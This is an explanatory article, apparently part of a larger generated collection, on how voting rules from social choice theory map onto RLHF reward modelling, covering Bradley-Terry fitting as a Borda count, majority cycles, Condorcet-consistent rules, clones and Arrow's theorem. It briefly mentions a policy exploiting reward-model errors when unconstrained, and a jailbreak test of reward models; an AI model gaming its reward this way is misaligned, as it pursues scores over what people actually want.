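# Voting rules and diverse human preferences in AI training

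## What problem do voting rules address in AI training?

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the preferences of many people into one collective choice. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such procedures, developed around elections and committees. Researchers have recently applied it to the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models partly on human judgments about which of two responses is better. The people who make these judgments, called raters, often disagree, but the training has to produce a single model. Any procedure that turns their conflicting judgments into one model acts as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

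### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At this stage it is bad at answering questions because it has only learned to continue text, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions. Developers first correct this by training the model on example answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which improves the answers based on people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022 using comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

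Developers first collect comparisons. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one or define what makes an answer good. In some interfaces, raters also record how much better the preferred response is. Raters in Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training, which discarded the strength of the preference.

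Next, developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. (In practice it is usually another language model, altered so that it puts out a number instead of text.) The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

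$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons and $y^+$ is the response that the rater chose. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model already puts the chosen response two points ahead, and about 2.13 if it puts that response two points behind. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

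The last step changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model a policy when they think of it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. They train the policy $\pi$ to earn high scores without straying too far from the model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ that it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

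The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the weight $\tau$ sets how strongly that departure is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximise its scores without constraint ends up exploiting its errors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, solves the same problem directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

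If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this can magnify small differences. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward model puts one of them half a point ahead, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to a 62–38 split among raters. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the favoured response more than 99% of the time. (The letter for this weight varies: Lambert writes it as β, and Halpern and colleagues as 1/β.)

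RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. Lambert describes RLHF as mostly handling what developers can't check this way, such as tone, style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people would probably disagree about these too.

### Disagreement that is more than noise

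Suppose 65 of 100 raters prefer one response and 35 prefer the other. The usual interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model treats these judgments as noisy measurements of one shared standard, by which the first response is somewhat better and the 35 raters made a mistake. But the same split could come from 65 people who would always pick the first response and 35 who would always pick the second. With one judgment per person, both cases produce the same data and the same fitted scores. The scores estimate a shared standard only if the raters have one. If the raters are divided, fitting the scores amounts to settling a dispute between them.

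*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often raters disagree about which of two responses is better. It uses the individual judgments from two datasets whose earlier releases had merged them into one verdict per pair. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs and disagreed on 39% of them, not counting pairs on which they reported only ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of 12,000 pairs, and the figure was 24%.

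The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length was the most common cause, present in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disputes and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift had one reply of 356 words and another of 53. Factual errors and garbled output played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data nonetheless scored one response above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed.

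Some of this disagreement may not reflect real differences in preference. Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons for it from the texts, which cannot show whether a rater would give the same verdict next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should ask this before asking how to aggregate ratings. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or changed their answers when the wording changed. Raters may also be answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

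That is a good reason to test raters' consistency first, but their votes still need to be counted. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments reflect stable preferences, and they recommend methods that respect the diversity of those preferences. Someone who reliably wants short answers will still disagree with someone who reliably wants long ones, however carefully a company screens them both.

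### A hundred raters and three responses

A small example brings in the terms that social choice theorists use for such disagreement. Someone asks a chatbot whether to move a father with dementia into a care home against his wishes. Response A recommends a course of action. Response B sets out both sides. Response C refers the user to a professional. Suppose that 100 raters each rank all three:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
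|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

Each of these rankings is understandable. The 40 want guidance, or at least some arguments if they can't get it. The 35 want to think the matter through, and they most dislike a machine telling people what to do with their parents. The 25 would leave the matter to a professional, but they feel that a chatbot should answer clearly if it answers at all.

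The complete list of everyone's rankings is the *preference profile*. From it one can work out the *win rate* of any response against any other, $P(y \succ y')$, which is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The *majority margin* is the difference between the shares on the two sides:

$$M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$$

A positive margin means that a majority prefers $y$. Swapping the two responses flips the sign. Three responses make three contests:

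| Contest | Raters for the first | Raters for the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 + 25 = 65 | 35 | 0.30 |
| B against C | 40 + 35 = 75 | 25 | 0.50 |
| C against A | 35 + 25 = 60 | 40 | 0.20 |

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that wins a majority vote against each other response in turn, though the majority may be different people each time. Here there is none, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. This pattern, in which a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first, is a *majority cycle*. Each of the 100 raters has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when their rankings are combined.

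The cycle would disappear if the 25 people who put C first had ranked B above A. B would then beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25, so B would be the Condorcet winner even though only 35 people put it first.

A reward model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each option a numerical score, and if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. A's score must exceed B's by about 0.62 to match the 65–35 result, and B's must exceed C's by about 1.10 to match the 75–25 result. A then leads C by about 1.72, which predicts that 85 out of 100 raters prefer A to C, but only 40 do. No three scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores must misrepresent at least one of them.

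With two responses, one can follow the majority, but with three or more, sensible voting methods can disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters whose majority preferences form a cycle, and three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner.

A theorem proved in 1951 by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why no voting rule is obviously the right one. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking. The rule should place one option above another whenever everybody does, and its ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that, with at least three options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that one person's preference between any two options always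 prevails. Every other rule violates at least one condition, usually by letting people's views of a third option affect the choice between two others.

### From elections to training

The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley and argues for a research programme more than it reports results. They argue that ordinary RLHF already aggregates people's preferences, but in a "rather intransparent or flawed" way, and propose making aggregation a separate step. Several raters would rank the same responses, developers would merge the rankings using a voting rule they had openly chosen, and the reward model would learn from the merged ranking. In another version, a model would learn to predict how different kinds of people rate a response, and developers would combine the predicted ratings of a simulated population that resembles the real one.

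*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that social choice methods remain rare in RLHF and that training resolves disagreement between raters only implicitly.

At about the same time as the position paper, Dai and Fleisig (2024) asked in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* how far the comparison with elections holds. They found several places where results about voting need to be reworked before they apply to training.

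Unlike an election, which has a fixed list of candidates, a prompt has endlessly many possible responses, and raters see only a few of them. Researchers also disagree about what should count as a candidate. The natural choice is a response to a given prompt, as in the example of the father with dementia. Dai and Fleisig prefer the prompt and response together, because one reward model has to score every such pair. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the candidates as possible settings of the model's parameters, which Conitzer and colleagues had thought conceptually intractable for people to vote on.

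Voting theory also commonly assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates. In AI training, a rater compares only a handful of pairs, and different raters see different pairs, so developers never see a complete set of rankings like that of the 100 raters. The trained model must extrapolate from these scattered comparisons to other responses and prompts. A rule that works well on complete rankings can fail on such sparse data.

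The model must also extrapolate to people other than the raters, because raters, many of whom are contractors, are seldom a representative sample of users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group does not lead to a policy that optimises society's preferences. A better voting rule would not fix this, because it can weigh only the votes collected.

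Lastly, an election chooses one winner for an office, or a few for a council, while reward modelling produces a score for every response, including responses that no rater has seen. The scores are then optimised to produce a policy, which is the result that matters in the end. Unlike a mayoral election, a policy can choose different options for different people, giving response A to some of those who ask about a parent's care and B or C to others. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that this could be fairer, since any single answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations that matter to one side. It also allows the use of voting rules that output a probability distribution, such as maximal lotteries.

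## Which voting rule does ordinary reward-model training carry out?

Ordinary reward-model training carries out the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none. The candidate with the most points wins.

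In the example of the father with dementia, A earns two points from each of the 40 raters who put it first and one from each of the 25 who put it second, for a total of 105. B earns 110 and C 85, so B wins.

Win rates are enough to calculate the result, even without complete ballots. A rater gives A one point for each response they like less than A, so A's average points per rater are the sum of its win rates (0.65 against B plus 0.40 against C). Dividing by the number of opponents gives the *Borda score*, a response's average win rate.

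| Response | Points from 100 raters | Sum of win rates | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 | 0.525 |
| B | 110 | 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 | 0.550 |
| C | 85 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.425 |

*An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* adds up majority margins instead, which produces the same ranking.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

The theorem holds in an idealised setting with a single prompt, exact win rates, and a reward model that is free to give each response any score. (A real reward model computes all its scores with one network, which ties them together and can break the result.) The proof here follows Halpern and colleagues. Let $D(y)$ be the share of response $y$ among the responses that raters compare, and suppose that chance alone decides which responses meet. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then

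$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The first step is to ask how the loss changes when one score, $r(y)$, goes up a little. The loss falls on the comparisons that $y$ wins and rises on those that it loses. Since the derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, the two effects add up to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y) \sum_{z} D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

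At the best scores this derivative is zero for every response, which gives an identity:

$$\underbrace{\sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)}_{\text{Borda score of } y} = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

On the left is the average win rate that $y$ actually has, and on the right is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for it. (A response that meets itself counts as a tie. With equal sampling, this changes the numbers in the table but not their order.)

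We can write the right-hand side as a function $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$, so that the Borda score of $y$ equals $f(r(y))$. Because $f$ is the same function for every response and each of its terms increases with $t$, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The fitted model matches each option's average win rate even when it mispredicts individual contests. With equal sampling, the best-fitting scores in the running example are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. With these scores, the model reverses two of the three majorities, predicting that 52 of 100 raters prefer B to A, when only 35 do, and that 57 prefer A to C, when only 40 do.

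The proof also assumes that the scores that minimize the loss are finite. If one response won every comparison, the loss would keep falling as its score rose and never reach a minimum. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* deals with such cases. In practice, a small penalty on large scores fixes the problem, and with equal sampling the responses are still ranked by Borda score.

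### From chess tournaments to hidden context

The mathematics dates from 1929, when the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo looked for a fair way to rank chess players who had not all played each other equally often. His method amounts to choosing the player strengths that make the observed results most likely, as *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) explains. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is now named after them.

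Halpern and colleagues note that the identity between actual and predicted win rates appears in Zermelo's work and in several later papers. All of these relied on the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model was true of the players. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to raters who disagree. Halpern and colleagues trace the version closest to theirs to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009).

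Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF. They study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind. When hidden context varies, the reward model has to combine conflicting judgments into one score, and by the theorem it does so by Borda count.

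Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Since the only options are to mention the grants or not, any rule that follows the majority would do the same.

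The underlying problem is that comparisons record which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the raters' rankings. A response ranked last therefore gets the same score from a rater who finds it slightly dull as from one who finds it ruinous. In their simulation, half the raters loved certain options and the other half found them worthless. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score and departed from average utility.

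They also tested reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Using jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4% of the prompts, a model trained only on the harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and a model trained on both for 25.1%. On ordinary questions, the harmlessness model did no better than guessing, picking the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time.

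As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, and judged each response by the low end of that range. The better of their two versions cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, but also lowered helpfulness accuracy from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is good evidence that mixing criteria does harm, but weaker evidence about Borda in particular, because almost any way of blending the two sets of labels would put the combined model somewhere in between.

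### What the trained policy inherits

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score, even if its lead is narrow.

Halpern and colleagues show that, with the penalty, the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, the new probability of a response divided by its old one, is higher for responses with higher Borda scores. Suppose the starting model in the running example gives all three responses equally often, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Training on the fitted scores then produces a policy that gives B about 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%. If the starting model gave A 60% of the time and the others 20% each, A would still be the most common response after training, at about 60%, but B would nearly double to 39%.

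DPO carries out the same voting rule without a reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, DPO's probability ratios also follow the Borda order.

### When a third response decides between two others

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a simple case in which Borda overrides a majority. Five people rank three colours:

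| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | red | green | blue |
| 3 | blue | red | green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. But three of the five raters put blue first, which makes blue the Condorcet winner. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these preferences scores red about 0.3 above blue, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

Without green, blue beats red three to two and gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. So Borda breaks Arrow's condition that a third option should not affect the ranking of two others.

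Green need not disappear altogether for this to happen. Against green, red's win rate is 1 and blue's is 0.6, so red gains 0.4 on blue. Against either of the other colours, red's win rate is 0.1 lower than blue's. If green makes up a share $g$ of the compared responses, red's lead in Borda score is

$$0.4\,g - 0.1\,(1 - g) = 0.5\,g - 0.1$$

Red therefore wins if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses, and blue wins if green makes up less. A language model usually writes the compared responses, so how often it writes "green" can determine whether the trained policy favours red or blue.

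Which pairs raters see matters as well. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the match with Borda for the case in which every pair gets the same number of votes, and warns that it may fail otherwise. With arbitrary pairings, training still matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, but the function $f$ is no longer the same for every response, so the last step of the proof fails. In the running example, suppose raters judge A against B 120 times for every 100 judgments of each other pair. That small imbalance is enough to put A ahead of B. (The tipping point is about 117.)

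More data does not fix this. Shirali and colleagues construct an example with two equally large groups of raters in which the response DPO ranks highest changes when the share of a third response rises from 2% to 4%, even with unlimited comparisons. They find a similar reversal with preferences estimated from a Pew survey of 5,101 people about electric cars. Those preferences come from a statistical model of the answers, so the second example uses more realistic numbers but does not show how often such reversals occur in actual training.

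### Broad support or a majority

There is a case for red in the colour example, even though the result may look like a failure. Nobody puts red last, while two of the five people put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours compromise, because it rewards broadly accepted responses and penalises divisive ones. This is arguably what a company should want for a chatbot that has to give millions of people much the same answer.

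*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) reports a more general defense of Borda by the mathematician Donald Saari, who considers it the more accurate reflection of what voters want because it uses their full rankings. Borda may pass over a Condorcet winner, but it has the modest safeguard of never picking a response that loses to every other by majority. Such a response always scores below one half, while the winner scores at least one half because that is the average Borda score across all responses.

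Critics reply that compromise can mean blandness. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of raters strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Borda picks medium, which few raters care for, although either long or short summaries would bring higher average satisfaction. A majority rule would also pick medium, because raters who want long summaries prefer medium to short, and those who want short summaries prefer medium to long.

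*Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* rejects both Saari's case for Borda and his objections to majority rule, and the dispute over elections is unlikely to end soon. For AI training, the dependence on which responses are sampled seems the more serious problem. A company that trains a model creates the list of candidates by sampling responses, usually without thinking of them as candidates. Ranking green between red and blue may be a sign that someone feels strongly about the difference between red and blue, but only if green is a sensible yardstick, and green wasn't chosen for that purpose.

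### Taking a majority vote first

Developers sometimes collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues list many projects that do this, usually because the developers regard the minority's judgments as noise. This changes the voting rule, because every win rate becomes either 1 or 0, and the sum of a response's win rates in the proof becomes the number of majority contests it wins. Ranking options by this number is *Copeland's rule*, named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in 1951.

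In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue now comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because it wins all its contests and every other response loses at least one. The penalty on large scores is needed because a response that wins every contest would otherwise have no finite best score. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this method Copeland RLHF.

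The drawback is that a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous vote. The method also can't choose between A, B and C in the care-home example, because each wins one contest and they all get the same score. A majority cycle like this one needs another rule to pick a winner.

### Does ordinary RLHF already find the Condorcet winner?

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF, with no majority vote, is Condorcet-consistent under assumptions that often hold in practice. They use this to explain why RLHF works well despite what the Borda theorem suggests.

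Xiao and colleagues assume that raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and that exactly one rater judges each pair. Different raters may judge different pairs, and the judgments may form a cycle. As before, the reward model may give each response any score. They justify using one rater per pair on the grounds that adding a second would double the cost. They also cite InstructGPT's training procedure, in which a rater ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons.

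Under these assumptions, each win rate is already 1 or 0 because only one person votes on each pair. Ordinary training therefore coincides with Copeland RLHF, and any response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. To extend this result to the policy, Xiao and colleagues also need the KL penalty to be small enough that its pull toward the starting model doesn't outweigh the scores.

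The assumptions do not fit all preference data. For example, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 do not fit because at least three raters judge each pair. Datasets with only two responses to each prompt fit if one rater judges each pair, but then the "Condorcet winner" is just the response that the rater chose.

A larger difficulty lies in the definition of a majority. Xiao and colleagues define win rates as shares of the comparisons in the dataset, so their guarantee concerns the sampled labels and not the population of raters. The colour example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that raters come from a large population with the same two-to-three split, and that a different person, drawn at random, judges each pair. Red always beats green. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.6, which leads to these outcomes:

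| Result in the dataset | Probability |
|---|---|
| Red wins both its comparisons and scores highest | 0.40 |
| Blue wins both its comparisons and scores highest | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| The labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

Blue is the population's Condorcet winner, but red comes first more often than blue. The theorem holds in each of these datasets, because the "Condorcet winner" in a dataset is whichever colour happened to win both its comparisons. If one person judges all three pairs, as in the InstructGPT procedure, that person's favourite wins, and it is blue 60% of the time.

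Real training also pools labels across prompts. A reward model is trained on many similar questions, each judged by different people, and it can't give every response an unrelated score. It will probably learn something closer to the average of those single judgments. An average of many ones and zeros is a win rate, which moves the result back towards Borda.

Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets, and recommend taking the majority vote when several raters judge each pair. This could reflect the population's majority preference if enough raters vote. If 60% of the population prefers one response, most of a panel of five randomly chosen raters will prefer it 68% of the time. A panel of 25 raises this to about 85%, at 25 times the labelling cost of current practice.

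## How do Condorcet-consistent rules choose when majorities form a cycle?

All Condorcet-consistent rules pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they differ only when there isn't. Most of them then choose from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. In the care-home example, the Smith set contains all three responses, because each loses to another. A fourth response that all 100 raters ranked last would fall outside it.

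The Smith set often leaves many candidates to choose from. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, simulated very large electorates with random rankings and found that the Smith set contained an average of 4.7 out of 10 candidates, and 22.9 out of 30. Real raters agree more than random ones do, so their Smith sets should be smaller, but a rule still has to choose among the candidates in them.

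### Five ways to break a cycle

In the care-home example, A beats B by a margin of 0.30, B beats C by 0.50, and C beats A by 0.20. Copeland's rule ignores the size of these margins and ends in a tie. Four other well-known rules use the margins, and all pick A.

*Minimax* picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is 0.20, B's is 0.30 and C's is 0.50, so minimax picks A.

*Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, builds a ranking by considering majorities from largest to smallest. It first accepts B over C, then A over B. The remaining majority, C over A, contradicts these two, so the rule discards it. The final ranking is A, B, C.

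*Schulze's method* compares chains of majorities. A chain from $y$ to $z$ starts with a response that $y$ beats, continues with one that this response beats, and so on until it reaches $z$. It is only as strong as its weakest link, and the best chain counts:

$$S(y,z) = \max_{\text{chains from } y \text{ to } z}\; \min_{\text{links}}\; M$$

One response places above another if its best chain to the other is stronger than the best chain back. A places above B because A beats B directly with strength 0.30, while B can reach A only through C, with strength 0.20. A reaches C through B, with links of 0.30 and 0.50, so $S(A,C) = 0.30$. C reaches A directly, with $S(C,A) = 0.20$, so A places above C even though C beats it head to head. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) gives another example, in which candidate b beats a directly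 with strength 4, but a places higher because it reaches b through c with links of 12 and 10.

*Kemeny's rule* picks, of all possible rankings, the one that agrees with the most individual judgments. Here that is A, B, C, which agrees with 65 raters on A over B, 75 on B over C and 40 on A over C, or 180 of the 300 judgments. The runner-up is B, C, A with 170.

In a three-way cycle without tied margins, these four rules always agree because each in effect discards the narrowest majority. Other Condorcet-consistent rules can still disagree with them. Foley and Maskin (2025) describe Black's method, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner and would therefore pick B. Baldwin's method repeatedly drops the response with the lowest Borda score, so it would drop C and then pick A.

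The 60 raters who prefer C to A have reason to complain, since C would have won if the model had never written B. Holliday and Pacuit, discussing a similar cycle, still think the fairest choice is the candidate with the smallest loss. They object to a new candidate changing the result only if a majority prefers the original winner to the new candidate. Here 75 raters prefer B to C, so it is legitimate for B's presence to prevent C from winning.

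### Near-copies of a response

With more than three responses, the rules can choose different winners. How a rule handles clones is important for AI training, because a language model may write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Formally, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone does not change whether any given outsider wins or whether one of the clones wins.

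Kemeny's rule fails this test in the care-home example. Suppose the model writes a second copy of C. The ranking that starts with A now goes against two majorities of 0.20, one for each copy of C, while the ranking B, C, C, A goes against a single majority of 0.30. The winner therefore changes from A to B.

Copeland's rule also fails, because adding two copies of B would give A three wins and make it the sole winner, while adding two copies of A would do the same for C.

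Minimax can even pick a response that loses to all the others. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer P to answer Q, and the model writes P in three wordings. Each version of P beats Q by 51 to 49, but raters' tastes in wording form a cycle, so each version also loses to another by 67 to 33. Minimax picks Q because its worst defeat is the narrowest, even though Q is outside the Smith set.

Schulze's method is independent of clones, and so is ranked pairs with suitable tie-breaking. This is a good reason to prefer them when a model writes the candidates.

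### More support and more raters

All five rules are *monotonic*, which means that a winning response still wins if some raters move it up their rankings and change nothing else. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves this for Schulze's method by showing that such a change cannot weaken any chain from the winner or strengthen any chain to it. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places, is not monotonic.

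Adding new raters causes another problem. *Participation* requires that nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner can guarantee this with at least four candidates and 25 voters. A violation of participation is called the *no-show paradox*. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered the number of voters to 12, using a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. They also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation with 11 or fewer voters.

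The failures can be severe. Holliday and Pacuit cite a six-candidate election in which adding two voters who rank a first and d last changes the Schulze winner from a to d. The new voters' rankings of the other four candidates alter the chains that connect a and d, and this outweighs their direct support for a.

Raters are paid and have little reason to abstain, so the incentive matters less in training than in elections. But the example would still be worrying if everyone were honest and always took part, because clear support for a candidate makes it lose. Holliday and Pacuit think the general participation requirement is too strong when majorities form cycles, and they defend a narrower one, that new voters who rank a winner first should not make it lose. Minimax meets this requirement, but Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method do not.

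Their own proposal, Split Cycle, discards the narrowest win in every cycle and elects whoever remains undefeated. It picks A in the care-home example, meets the narrower requirement and is independent of clones. However, it sometimes leaves several winners. In their simulation, the average number of winners was 1.16 with 10 candidates and 1.62 with 30.

### Thousands of responses

For 1,000 responses to a prompt, using Copeland's rule or minimax requires checking each of the 499,500 pairs only once. The running time of Schulze's method grows with the cube of the number of responses, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains. For 1,000 responses, that is about a billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Ranked pairs takes roughly as long with efficient bookkeeping and a fixed tie-breaking rule.

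Kemeny's rule is much harder to compute. Ten responses have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Some algorithms avoid checking them all, but no known algorithm is fast in every case, so the rule is a poor choice for ranking thousands of responses.

| Rule | Choice in the care-home example | Always picks from the Smith set | Independent of clones | Practical for thousands of responses |
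|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | tie | yes | no | yes |
| Minimax | A | no | no | yes |
| Ranked pairs | A | yes | yes, with suitable tie-breaking | yes |
| Schulze | A | yes | yes | yes |
| Kemeny | A | yes | no | no |

These calculations assume that the developer already knows every majority margin. Collecting half a million reliable margins for one prompt would be far more expensive than any of the calculations, except perhaps Kemeny's.

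### Arrow's theorem

All of these rules let B affect the order of A and C. Arrow's theorem shows that this is hard to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states it for procedures that turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. If there are at least three options and such a procedure satisfies *unanimity* (it puts $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone does) and *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (its order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person orders those two), then it has a *dictator*, a person whose strict preferences it always follows.

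One standard proof finds the dictator by repeatedly shrinking a group of raters. Call a group *decisive* if the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone in the group does, for any $x$ and $y$. By unanimity, the group of all raters is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more raters contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single rater, who is the dictator.

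The rankings in the care-home example show how a group shrinks. Suppose the 75 raters who prefer B to C are decisive, so that B ranks above C. They consist of 40 raters with the ranking A, B, C and 35 with the ranking B, C, A. Now consider where the collective ranking puts A:

- If A ranks above C, the 40 have prevailed on that pair, although the other 60 raters all prefer C to A.
- If A does not rank above C, it must rank below B. In that case the 35 have prevailed on B over A, although the other 65 all prefer A to B.

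Independence implies that the group that prevailed will prevail again whenever raters split the same way on that pair, regardless of how they rank the third response.

It remains to show that if the 40 can decide one pair against everyone else, they can decide every pair. Suppose they can put A above C when everyone else disagrees. Let the 40 rank A, C, B, and let all the others put C above both A and B. The collective ranking then has A above C because of the 40, and C above B by unanimity, so it has A above B. This holds however the other raters order A and B, so by independence the 40 can always put A above B. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, which makes the 40 decisive.

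### What the theorem means for a reward model

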